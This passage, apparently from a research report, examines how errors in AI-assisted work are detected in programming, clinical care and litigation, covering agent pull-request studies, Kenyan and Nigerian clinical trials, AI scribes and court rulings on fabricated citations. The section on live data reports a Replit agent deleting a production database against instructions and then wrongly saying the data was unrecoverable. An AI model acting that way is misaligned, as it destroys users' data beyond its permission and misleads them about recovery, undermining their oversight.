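Panels can also do better when accepting a claim takes more than a simple majority. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* had five models check facts in summaries of cancer research. When more models had to accept a claim, the panel accepted fewer claims that experts considered invented. Agreement with the experts peaked when four of the five had to accept. A stricter rule will usually reject more true claims too, so someone has to review the rejected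 claims.

### Deciding what a fixed check can settle

A firm could combine these tools by letting a model decide which requirements a simple program can check and which need a judge. Suppose a financial firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the model assigns that decision to a program, the program may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will review it further.

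In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort 832 requirements in this way. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on the text of real regulations, and none was consistently the most cautious. On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, they tended to make the same mistake, calling a rule mechanical (one that a program could settle) when it wasn't. When all four called one of these rules mechanical, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 67% for calling every rule mechanical.

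One of these rules forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can't verify this by reading the system's consent field, because the agent fills in that field. In a clinic, checking an AI scribe's allergy entry against a problem list that the scribe also wrote would have the same flaw.

The set of credit rules is small, and a model labeled the regulations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is still safer for people who know the work to do the sorting once, in advance.

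### What a machine can cover in each profession

In programming, tests can cover any behaviour that somebody has specified as an input and an expected result. Such behaviour makes up a large part of the work, larger than in the other three professions. Tests do not check whether the specification was right or whether the code is maintainable.

In law, a program with access to a full database can determine whether a case exists, whether the name matches and whether the quoted words appear in the judgment. A lawyer still has to read the judgment to know whether it supports the argument. A citation checker also cannot detect a missing precedent, because it only looks up the cases that are cited.

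Automatic checking of clinical notes depends on keeping the recording or transcript, which a judge model can compare with the note to find many additions and alterations and a minority of omissions. If neither was kept, a program can still flag an impossible dose or a misspelt drug name, but not an invented aspirin allergy, because that entry is well formed. Neither kind of check establishes that the treatment plan is sound.

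A newsroom can compare a quotation with a recording, much as a lawyer searches a judgment. That comparison doesn't show whether the quoted person told the truth or whether a document is genuine. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) planted a fake news article among the sources of AI forecasting systems. The models could not tell the fakes from real news when shown each passage alone, but they picked out the fake in 94% of cases when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated. A reporter with a single leaked document has no such hint and has to find someone who was in a position to know whether it is genuine.

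## Follow-up of deployed systems: merged code and patient care

Experiments can measure what share of planted errors a check catches, but not how often errors get past it in ordinary work. To measure that, researchers have to follow real outputs after people have begun to rely on them. They also need the total number of AI-assisted outputs to calculate a failure rate. Programming is the easiest place to start because open-source projects publish every code change and its later history.

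### Ninety days after the merge

Coding agents usually leave a trace when they open a pull request, such as a recognizable branch name. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened by August 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The detailed part of the collection covers 33,596 of them (3.6%), from projects with more than 100 stars (roughly, users' bookmarks).

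Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared these with 4,027 pull requests by people, for a total of 37,623, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. For each merged pull request, Kraishan found the file it changed most and retrieved every later change to that file. Kraishan counted the original pull request as reverted if the message on a later change marked that change as a revert, meaning that it undid earlier work.

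| Author | Merged changes followed | Share with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. The combined rate for the five agents is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but that is because Codex supplied three quarters of their merged changes. The combined rate for the other four is about 13%.

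The Codex result is less impressive than it looks. The human changes all came from 810 projects where agents were also active. The five agents together opened only 9,750 pull requests in those projects, so at least 45% of the Codex changes in the table came from other projects, where maintainers may be more or less likely to undo changes.

A revert is also an imperfect sign of an error. The later change may have undone somebody else's work on the same file, so a file that many people edit will collect reverts regardless of who wrote the change being studied. Some errors leave no revert, because a maintainer rewrites the faulty function instead.

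Kraishan also searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times as long as the others', and the differences between agents and people were negligible per line. These counts depend heavily on the search pattern. One early version wrongly matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count in that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

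The length of a merge also distorts the figures for later changes. The median was 0.5 follow-up changes per 100 altered lines after a merge by Claude Code and 5.3 after a merge by a person. Claude Code's merges were typically 495 lines long and people's were 52, so both rates amount to two or three follow-up changes per merge.

Kraishan concludes that the build-up of bad code some people feared has not appeared, at least within 90 days. This may be because agents write cautious, conventional code or because people give them small, well-defined jobs, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

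### Three studies, three kinds of defect

Other researchers got different results from the same collection. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how often bugs were introduced by 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

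Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) reported less reassuring results in *Beyond Bug Fixes*. They studied 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, running SonarQube, a program that inspects code for likely problems, on each project before and after the fix. In 190 cases (15.7%), the fix added at least one new problem. They concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

Of the 1,190 problems that SonarQube found, 1,059 were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but would not make a program give wrong answers. The most common was the same text repeated in several places. A single pull request accounted for 233 problems. Only 48 of the 1,190 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe class. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of inputs, which normally crashes a Python program when it reaches that line. Cynthia and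 colleagues did not scan human fixes, so 15.7% may be better or worse than what people manage.

The late-fee function that charges customers a day early shows how much depends on the definition of a defect.

| Study | What counts as a defect | Human comparison? | Would the late-fee error count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | A revert on the same file, or a risky pattern in the new lines | Yes | Only if a maintainer undid the whole change |
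| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | A change that introduced a bug | Yes | Yes, once somebody had found the bug |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A new warning from SonarQube | No | No |

The late-fee function is valid, tidy code, so SonarQube would not flag it. A maintainer who learned of the error would change one character, and the project's history would show a correction but no revert. A search for changes that introduced bugs could trace the error to the right pull request. But researchers usually find such changes by working back from a later fix, so they miss bugs nobody has noticed.

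The three studies are therefore compatible. Agents' merged code often has untidy features but seems to cause about as much trouble as human code in the same kind of project. However, all three studies draw on the same collection, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also describe agents from 2025, which were much weaker than today's. Some of the "human" pull requests may come from people who used AI without leaving a trace.

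Maintainers had also chosen to merge all of this code. That check can be demanding, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests. It is hard to tell how demanding the check was here, because review records cover only 5.4% of the pull requests from Codex, the agent with the lowest revert rate. If maintainers merged most of the rest after a glance, the low rate is due more to the model and its tasks than to the reviewers.

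### Half a million lines and one deleted database

With a good enough test suite, a project can accept far more code than anyone could read. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how the project moved to a different language, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines of the original per day, so the engineer cannot have checked the work by reading all of it. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025 and has an interest in the story.)

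A translated program is unusually easy to check automatically. Most of Bun's tests run the finished program from the outside, so they work on either version. Where no test exists, an engineer can give both versions the same input and compare the results, using the old program's output as the expected result. Differences that the tests don't cover can still go unnoticed, and the new version may repeat the old one's mistakes. But users can keep the old version until the new one is ready, and go back to it if something breaks.

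An agent that works directly on live data has no such protection. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming tools company. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

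Lemkin was the first person who could notice the error, and by then the agent had already made it. Undoing the agent's code would not have restored the records, so recovery depended on a backup that the agent had said was useless. If the agent had been working on a copy of the database, Lemkin would have lost a few minutes. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that coding can be hazardous when a model's output takes effect without any safeguard.

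### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

In one of the best-documented follow-ups from medicine, the model checks the clinician's work instead of drafting it. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have about three years of training. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but may then ignore it.

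*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. About 29% of visits in that group had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% in the other group, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

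Those error rates are very high, and they depend on who is judging. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda.

A warning helps only if the clinician acts on it. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, even among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda then started coaching these clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. In the group where the tool ran without showing alerts, the share stayed at about 40%.

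Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients. Patients may also be poor judges of treatment. Those who received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), so a clinic that treated seeking care elsewhere as a warning sign would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

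Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. In one, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases it had failed to help, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. Staff file a report only when they suspect that something went wrong, so the reports are not a reliable measure of how many errors occurred.

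A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients more closely. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics, and experts judged whose treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians used AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The notes in the AI group were clearly better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

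Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of cases. The clinician is the first person who can reject such advice, and can do so while the patient is still in the room. If the tool misses a real problem, the clinician gets no alert, and the first sign of the error may be that the patient returns sicker.

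Individual successes are easier to see. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a child with a suspected heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would otherwise have missed it. The case shows that the tool can help, but measuring how often it does also requires counting the children it missed.

### Better notes, the same patients

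The Penda trial found better notes but unchanged outcomes, which might only mean that it was too small. A study in Nigeria suggests another explanation. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A physician on site examined the same patient separately, provided the treatment, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

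The health workers liked the comments and changed the prescriptions in their plans for 54% of patients. Three academic physicians who had only the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The revised plans would not have detected significantly more cases of any of the three.

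The health workers were also poor at picking out the model's useful recommendations. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient on average, and they followed about a third. They chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

A reviewer who reads a note can judge whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms in it, but the note can be consistent even if the health worker never asked about a symptom or wrote it down wrongly. This is a problem for the first Penda study, whose physicians saw only the records, and for any audit of AI-written notes that has nothing to compare them with. The Nigerian study is small, with 491 visits in its blinded comparison, and its health workers would otherwise have referred most of the patients to a doctor. But unlike most audits, it included a second person who had met the patient.

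### Minutes saved by AI scribes

Most large studies of AI scribes have measured the doctor's workload. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial in which two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla, both improved doctors' well-being. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 23 studies that also found a lighter workload, though most of the studies were low quality.

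A scribe that regularly wrote down the wrong dose could have produced all of these results, so long as the doctors didn't notice.

Other studies have rated the notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a comparison of AI and human scribes over 710 emergency visits. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI's were worse for children. Doctors also typed more of the note themselves when they used the AI, perhaps because they were correcting it. In a trial with 18 emergency physicians, DAX scored 39 on a note-quality scale and its competitor Abridge scored 36.5. Such scales measure clarity and organisation as well as accuracy, so a clear, well-organised note with an invented allergy could still score well.

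Audits that look for particular errors keep finding omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that none was consistently free of errors and all six omitted information. The effects of these errors on patients are still largely unknown, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists them among the questions that need research.

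The doctor who signs the note is the first person who can catch a scribe's error, and some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a note from a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic in which the stomach medicine pantoprazole had become "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. In another, the scribe misheard the heart drug nebivolol and wrote that the patient reported having no fun. A third draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only talked about past cancer treatment. The clinic's doctors caught that error too, but a colleague who had not been in the room would have had little reason to doubt it.

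### Portal replies that no patient received

In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth College presented an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians on a hospital's messaging portal. The conversations consist of messages that patients sent between 2020 and 2024 and the replies that clinicians wrote. The researchers used nearly all of them to train models and tested the models' drafts on a few hundred others. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the hospital did not use the models on live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

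The researchers scored each draft by how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn it into their own reply. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of its own text matched theirs. Its combined score was 26%, which the researchers interpret as a 26% saving in edits.

That score is less poor than it sounds, because one clinician's reply, used as the draft for another's, scored only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, and the measure counts every difference as an edit. Deleting a harmless sentence of sympathy counts the same as deleting a dangerous instruction. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how much time drafts might save but very little about how often they are wrong.

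Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas three small models with minimal instructions did so in only 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. This pattern matters for safety. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

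In a clinic that used such drafts, the clinician would have the first chance to notice the missing question, just before sending the reply. That safeguard is weak, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment corrected only about a third of the planted errors. The patient would have the next chance, but she could not tell from a sensible message about diet that a question was missing. If she was pregnant, she might find out weeks later, and would probably not connect the delay with the reply.

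If AI decides which messages a clinician reads first, an error can remove even that safeguard. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on 2,000 past messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians had found a hazard in 165 of the messages. No tool, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both recognised 80% of the hazards and cleared 80% of the harmless messages. Among the arrangements that met the researchers' safety target, the one with the fewest misses still overlooked 5 hazards per 1,000 messages. It sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, which would have reduced clinicians' reading by about an eighth.

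### Tracing a wrong line

Suppose the cardiologist had signed the note saying that chemotherapy was continuing, when the patient had finished it a year earlier. A surgeon who read the note might postpone the patient's hip operation. Someone would have to suspect the record to discover the mistake. By then, like the invented aspirin allergy, the line may have spread to other documents that seem to confirm it. The cardiologist's signature on the original note does not show whether the cardiologist or the scribe wrote the line. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the only remaining evidence of what was said is what the cardiologist and the patient remember.

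Even after finding the false line, an investigator could not be sure it had caused any harm. The surgeon may have had other reasons to wait, or the operating theatre may have been full. If the patient then falls and breaks the bad hip, the fall could be due to the delay, the patient's age or a loose rug.

A programmer with a similar problem has much better tools. A project's version history shows which change introduced each line, when, and from whose account. The programmer can also run the old version on the same input to see whether the fault disappears, whereas nobody can repeat a year of a patient's life with a corrected note to see whether the outcome changes.

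Some medical tools do not even keep the text of their answers. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, let 131 patients, who found the tool easy to use, ask an AI assistant about their own test results. Apart from some initial checks, nobody logged the assistant's answers or reviewed them systematically for errors, so the study has no error rate.

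Data from many patients can reveal harm that nobody could trace in a single case, but a small increase in harm can take millions of visits to detect. In the trial at Penda, about 0.35% of patients died or went to hospital. If a scribe's errors put one more patient in every 10,000 in hospital, the rate would rise to 0.36%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would need about 5.5 million visits in each group. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so it would need more than 25 years to fill both groups. A clinic therefore can't conclude that a scribe has no such effect just because it hasn't noticed one.

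Penda and the Nigerian researchers randomly assigned which clinicians received the tool or which plan a reviewer read first, so differences in the patients are unlikely to explain their results. None of the three code studies assigned tasks at random, and agents may have had the easier ones. The code studies therefore provide strong evidence of what happened to each change, but only weak evidence of why. The medical trials can isolate a tool's effect, but they measure outcomes that most errors would not visibly alter.

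Neither kind of study shows how much of coding's safety comes from its checks. To measure this, researchers would have to compare merged changes of similar difficulty from projects with thorough tests and projects with hardly any. Clinics that check a random sample of signed notes against recordings would learn how many errors remain per hundred notes, without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

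## Court decisions on fabricated citations

When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, a judge may say so in a public ruling that names the lawyer. The opposing side has a reason to look for such errors, and both it and the judge can check citations against an external record. A clinic, by contrast, may never find out that a signed note contains an error. Litigation has also produced what is probably the largest public list of AI errors in any profession.

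A long list of court decisions does not necessarily mean that the task is dangerous, because the features of legal work that stop false citations also put them on record. Lawyers have to cite authority for most points of law, so a brief is full of claims that someone can look up. An opponent who can't find a case has a reason to tell the judge, who then explains the ruling in writing. A doctor who notices an invented allergy in a draft note deletes it, leaving no public record of the error.

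### What the list counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions by courts and tribunals around the world. Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by generative AI. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, though he includes some decisions where the court did not confirm that AI was involved. The database leaves out false citations that no court discussed. It counts matters rather than citations, so a brief with one invented case adds as much to the total as a brief with twenty.

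The total was 149 in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and has grown quickly since.

| Date | Matters listed |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| January 2026 | 912 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |

The October figure comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), which reports that 1,264 of the matters date from 2026. The other 939 date from the previous three years.

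In April 2026, people representing themselves accounted for 803 of the 1,345 matters on the list (60%), lawyers for 509 (38%) and judges for 16, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The list probably undercounts this error, because finding it takes more than a search for the case name. Demir asked models to choose what a court had cited a case for, with "none of these" as an option. When the right answer was not listed, the six general-purpose language models still picked a wrong one 38–86% of the time.

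### Errors the other side found

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them, and in June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Castel attached one of the invented judgments, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his opinion. eDiscovery Today mentions a similar ruling from eight days earlier, about a self-represented plaintiff.

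Some lawyers have submitted more fabricated citations after being caught. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyers noticed that the borrower's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The borrower's lawyer conceded a serious error in the reply brief, but that brief cited more invented cases. The appeal papers contained 23 in all. In a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. The court ordered the lawyer responsible to explain, and the response also contained false citations, according to the New York State Bar Association.

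An opposing lawyer can report an error, but the judge has to act on the report. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a mother had asked for a protective order for her son, saying his father was abusing him. The father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent case. The brief also misread the statute by treating one of its four separate definitions of abuse, fear of imminent serious injury, as a requirement. The mother's lawyer promptly told the trial judge about both errors.

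The judge ruled for the father in December 2024, in a passage copied almost word for word from the brief, including a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. The appeal court's decision never mentions AI, so the invented case may have had another source. But the example shows that an error can get through even after a motivated opponent has found it and told the person who could correct it.

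### Errors only the judge noticed

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer's suit over unpaid fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. The city's lawyers cited four in two filings, and the plaintiff's lawyers cited two in another. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find the cases and in December 2025 ordered all four lawyers to explain. None of them had known about any of the invented cases until then.

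Two lawyers signed each brief and two more on the other side received it, so four people could have caught the fabricated citations. But neither the lawyers who drafted the briefs nor the local lawyers who added their signatures had checked the AI's citations. One of the local lawyers had let a co-counsel sign for him without reading the documents himself. Both drafters trusted AI with their own research, so it is unsurprising that they did not look for its mistakes in their opponent's. If one lawyer in a case uses AI without checking it, the opposing lawyer may well be more likely than average to do the same, which would make the opponent a weaker check in the cases that need one.

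Courts have started to penalise lawyers who miss an opponent's false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) explains that the court also refused to make that lawyer pay the other side's fees, because the other side had not reported the fakes and apparently had not noticed them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges found at least three apparently invented cases while preparing for the hearing. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had told the court.

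Lawyers may have reasonable grounds for not checking an opponent's citations. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers used to look up an opponent's case only if it seemed off or supported an unusual point. An invented case that supported an uncontroversial point would not have prompted a check, and a lawyer paid by the hour would have had trouble justifying the time. Some lawyers also lack the tools. One public defence lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that a Westlaw subscription cost too much, which left only a free database from the state bar.

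### Errors in the ruling itself

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, Torres had asked a family court for shared custody of a dog after his domestic partnership ended. Munoz's lawyer refused in a letter that cited two invented cases, and Munoz's sworn statement cited one of them again. Torres's lawyer did not check either citation. After the hearing, the court asked her to write up the decision against her own client, a common practice. Her draft cited both invented cases, and the court signed it.

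Torres's side pointed out that the cases were fictional only on appeal, after Munoz's lawyer had cited them again. Munoz's lawyer then defended them as valid published precedents and supplied an invented date and more invented citations for one of them. She did not admit that this case was fictional until the court demanded a copy from an official source. The appeal court fined her $5,000 and reported her to the state bar. The court agreed that relying on fictional cases was an error, but Torres still lost because his own lawyer had put them in the order.

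AI's role here is uncertain. Munoz said she had found one of the cases in an article on Reddit, and her lawyer conceded only that AI tools might have supplied some of the false details. The lawyer also told the court she had assumed someone had vetted the citations because they were already in the official record, which is the same mistake as trusting an invented aspirin allergy because it appears in three places.

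Judges have used AI in their own rulings too. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals issued a decision in a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix and later withdrew it. A lawyer for CorMedix had written to the court about errors in the decision, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In a letter to a senator, Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that he told the senator draft opinions normally go through several layers of review, but this one was an early draft that should never have gone on the public docket. The decision was therefore published without that review.

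In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate issued an order that temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. The order named people who had no part in the case, and Wingate replaced it after the errors came to light. His staff had used AI, and he said the order was a draft that should not have gone out. In October 2026 a federal appeal court vacated his later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

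No published study seems to count how often each of these people finds the error. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases involving lawyers but does not separate those found by opponents from those found by judges. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often point out the fakes and judges sometimes discover them. A researcher could count who found the error by reading the rulings on Charlotin's list, although some rulings probably don't record who noticed first.

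### Who pays

Penalties for the person who filed the document range from a warning to the loss of a livelihood. Among the 50 most recent entries in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 16 of 28 self-represented people received only a warning, compared with 4 of 21 lawyers. Near the severe end, a federal appeal court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. How a lawyer responds also seems to matter. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error. However, lawyers who quickly admitted errors may also have made smaller ones, so the admission may not fully explain the difference.

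Fabricated citations also cost the opposing party money, because searching for a case that doesn't exist can take longer than finding one that does. Courts sometimes order the filer to repay these costs, but otherwise the opponent bears them. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Illinois case in which a brief misrepresented the law 14 times, and the court ordered a lawyer and a law firm to pay a total of $59,500.

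Fabricated citations also take up the court's time. In *Withers*, six invented cases led to a hearing, a cancelled trial and a 23-page order. Six months passed between Aycock's first order about the citations and the final sanctions, with no progress on the underlying dispute over who owed whom for legal work. The fines totaled $8,000, and Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, so both clients had to find new ones.

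All of this can happen without changing who wins. Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers lose their credibility but still win because they were right on the merits. Neals's corrected opinion in the CorMedix case reached the same result as the withdrawn one. In these cases the checks kept the errors from changing the result, which matters most to the parties, though the filer was humiliated and everyone else lost time.

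In *H. C. v. Contreras*, by contrast, a family went without a valid ruling on a child's safety for 17 months. The invented case was not the only cause. The misread statute may have influenced the judge more, and the appeal court also objected that the judge had ignored a request for a full written explanation. In the dog case, the effect of the invented cases is unknown. The hearing left no transcript, so there is no record of what the family court relied on before Torres's lawyer wrote the order.

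A penalty can also decide the case, so a client can lose without a ruling on the merits because of research the client never saw. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions over a lawyer's AI-generated citations.

### The errors that nobody caught

Every entry on Charlotin's list is there because several things happened:

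entries = filings with invented material × share that someone notices × share that a court writes about × share that Charlotin learns of

The list grew almost fifteenfold between June 2025 and October 2026, but the number of bad filings may not have grown as much. Lawyers and judges now know what to look for, judges may be more willing to write about what they find, and a well-known database attracts tips. More people also use AI to write legal documents. Any of these could account for much of the growth, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. The problem has persisted, with false citations reaching courts in at least 1,264 matters decided in the first ten months of 2026.

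There is direct evidence of errors that escaped. After Aycock found two invented cases in one of the plaintiff's filings in *Withers*, a lawyer on that side checked every citation in all of them. One of the invented cases turned up in a second document, and several others contained misstatements of law, including a fake quotation. Neither the opponents nor the judge had reported those. In another matter on the list, a court warned a self-represented man without establishing whether his brief contained invented cases. Charlotin ran his own citation checker on the brief and found at least two. (He offers demonstrations of the checker to interested users, so he has a reason to publicise such finds.)

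Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates that there has been one documented case of AI hallucination per 41,000 American lawsuits since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, notes that this figure omits undetected cases and counts lawsuits in which nobody used AI. It therefore understates the error rate for AI-assisted briefs by an amount that can't be determined.

The same gap makes it hard to say who is most at risk. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the law firms in the 114 cases had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Small firms may check less because they have fewer people to do it. They may also write a large share of all briefs, or use free chatbots more than big firms do. Or big firms may make just as many errors but catch them before filing, in which case the list would reflect differences in internal review.

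Researchers could estimate how many fabricated citations go undetected by drawing a random sample of court filings and looking up every citation. Comparing the filings that contain fabricated citations with Charlotin's database would show what share went unnoticed in court or unrecorded in the database. Without that figure, we don't know whether the checks in litigation catch most fabricated citations or only a small part of them.

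### Letters, contracts and settlements

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that lawyers send out 1,000 briefs and 1,000 advice letters, each containing one invented case. Opponents or judges notice the error in 400 of the briefs, and 200 of those lead to a ruling that reaches the list. Only one of the errors in the letters is discovered, in a later lawsuit, and it also reaches the list. Judging by the list, briefs would seem 200 times as hazardous as letters, even though more errors went unnoticed in the letters (999) than in the briefs (600).

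In the dog case, the invented cases first appeared in a private letter, in which Munoz's lawyer used them to argue that Torres had no claim. Torres's lawyer did not look them up. If Torres had read the letter and given up, he would have lost the dog because of two cases that did not exist, and no one would have known. The letter was not part of the record on appeal, and the judges saw it only because they demanded it while deciding whether to punish its author.

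An invented citation is even less likely to be caught in an advice letter, because the letter goes to the lawyer's own client, who usually can't judge the answer and often has no access to a legal database. If the letter cites an invented case to show that a claim is weak, the client may accept a low settlement. The settlement ends the dispute, so no opponent or judge will read the citation.

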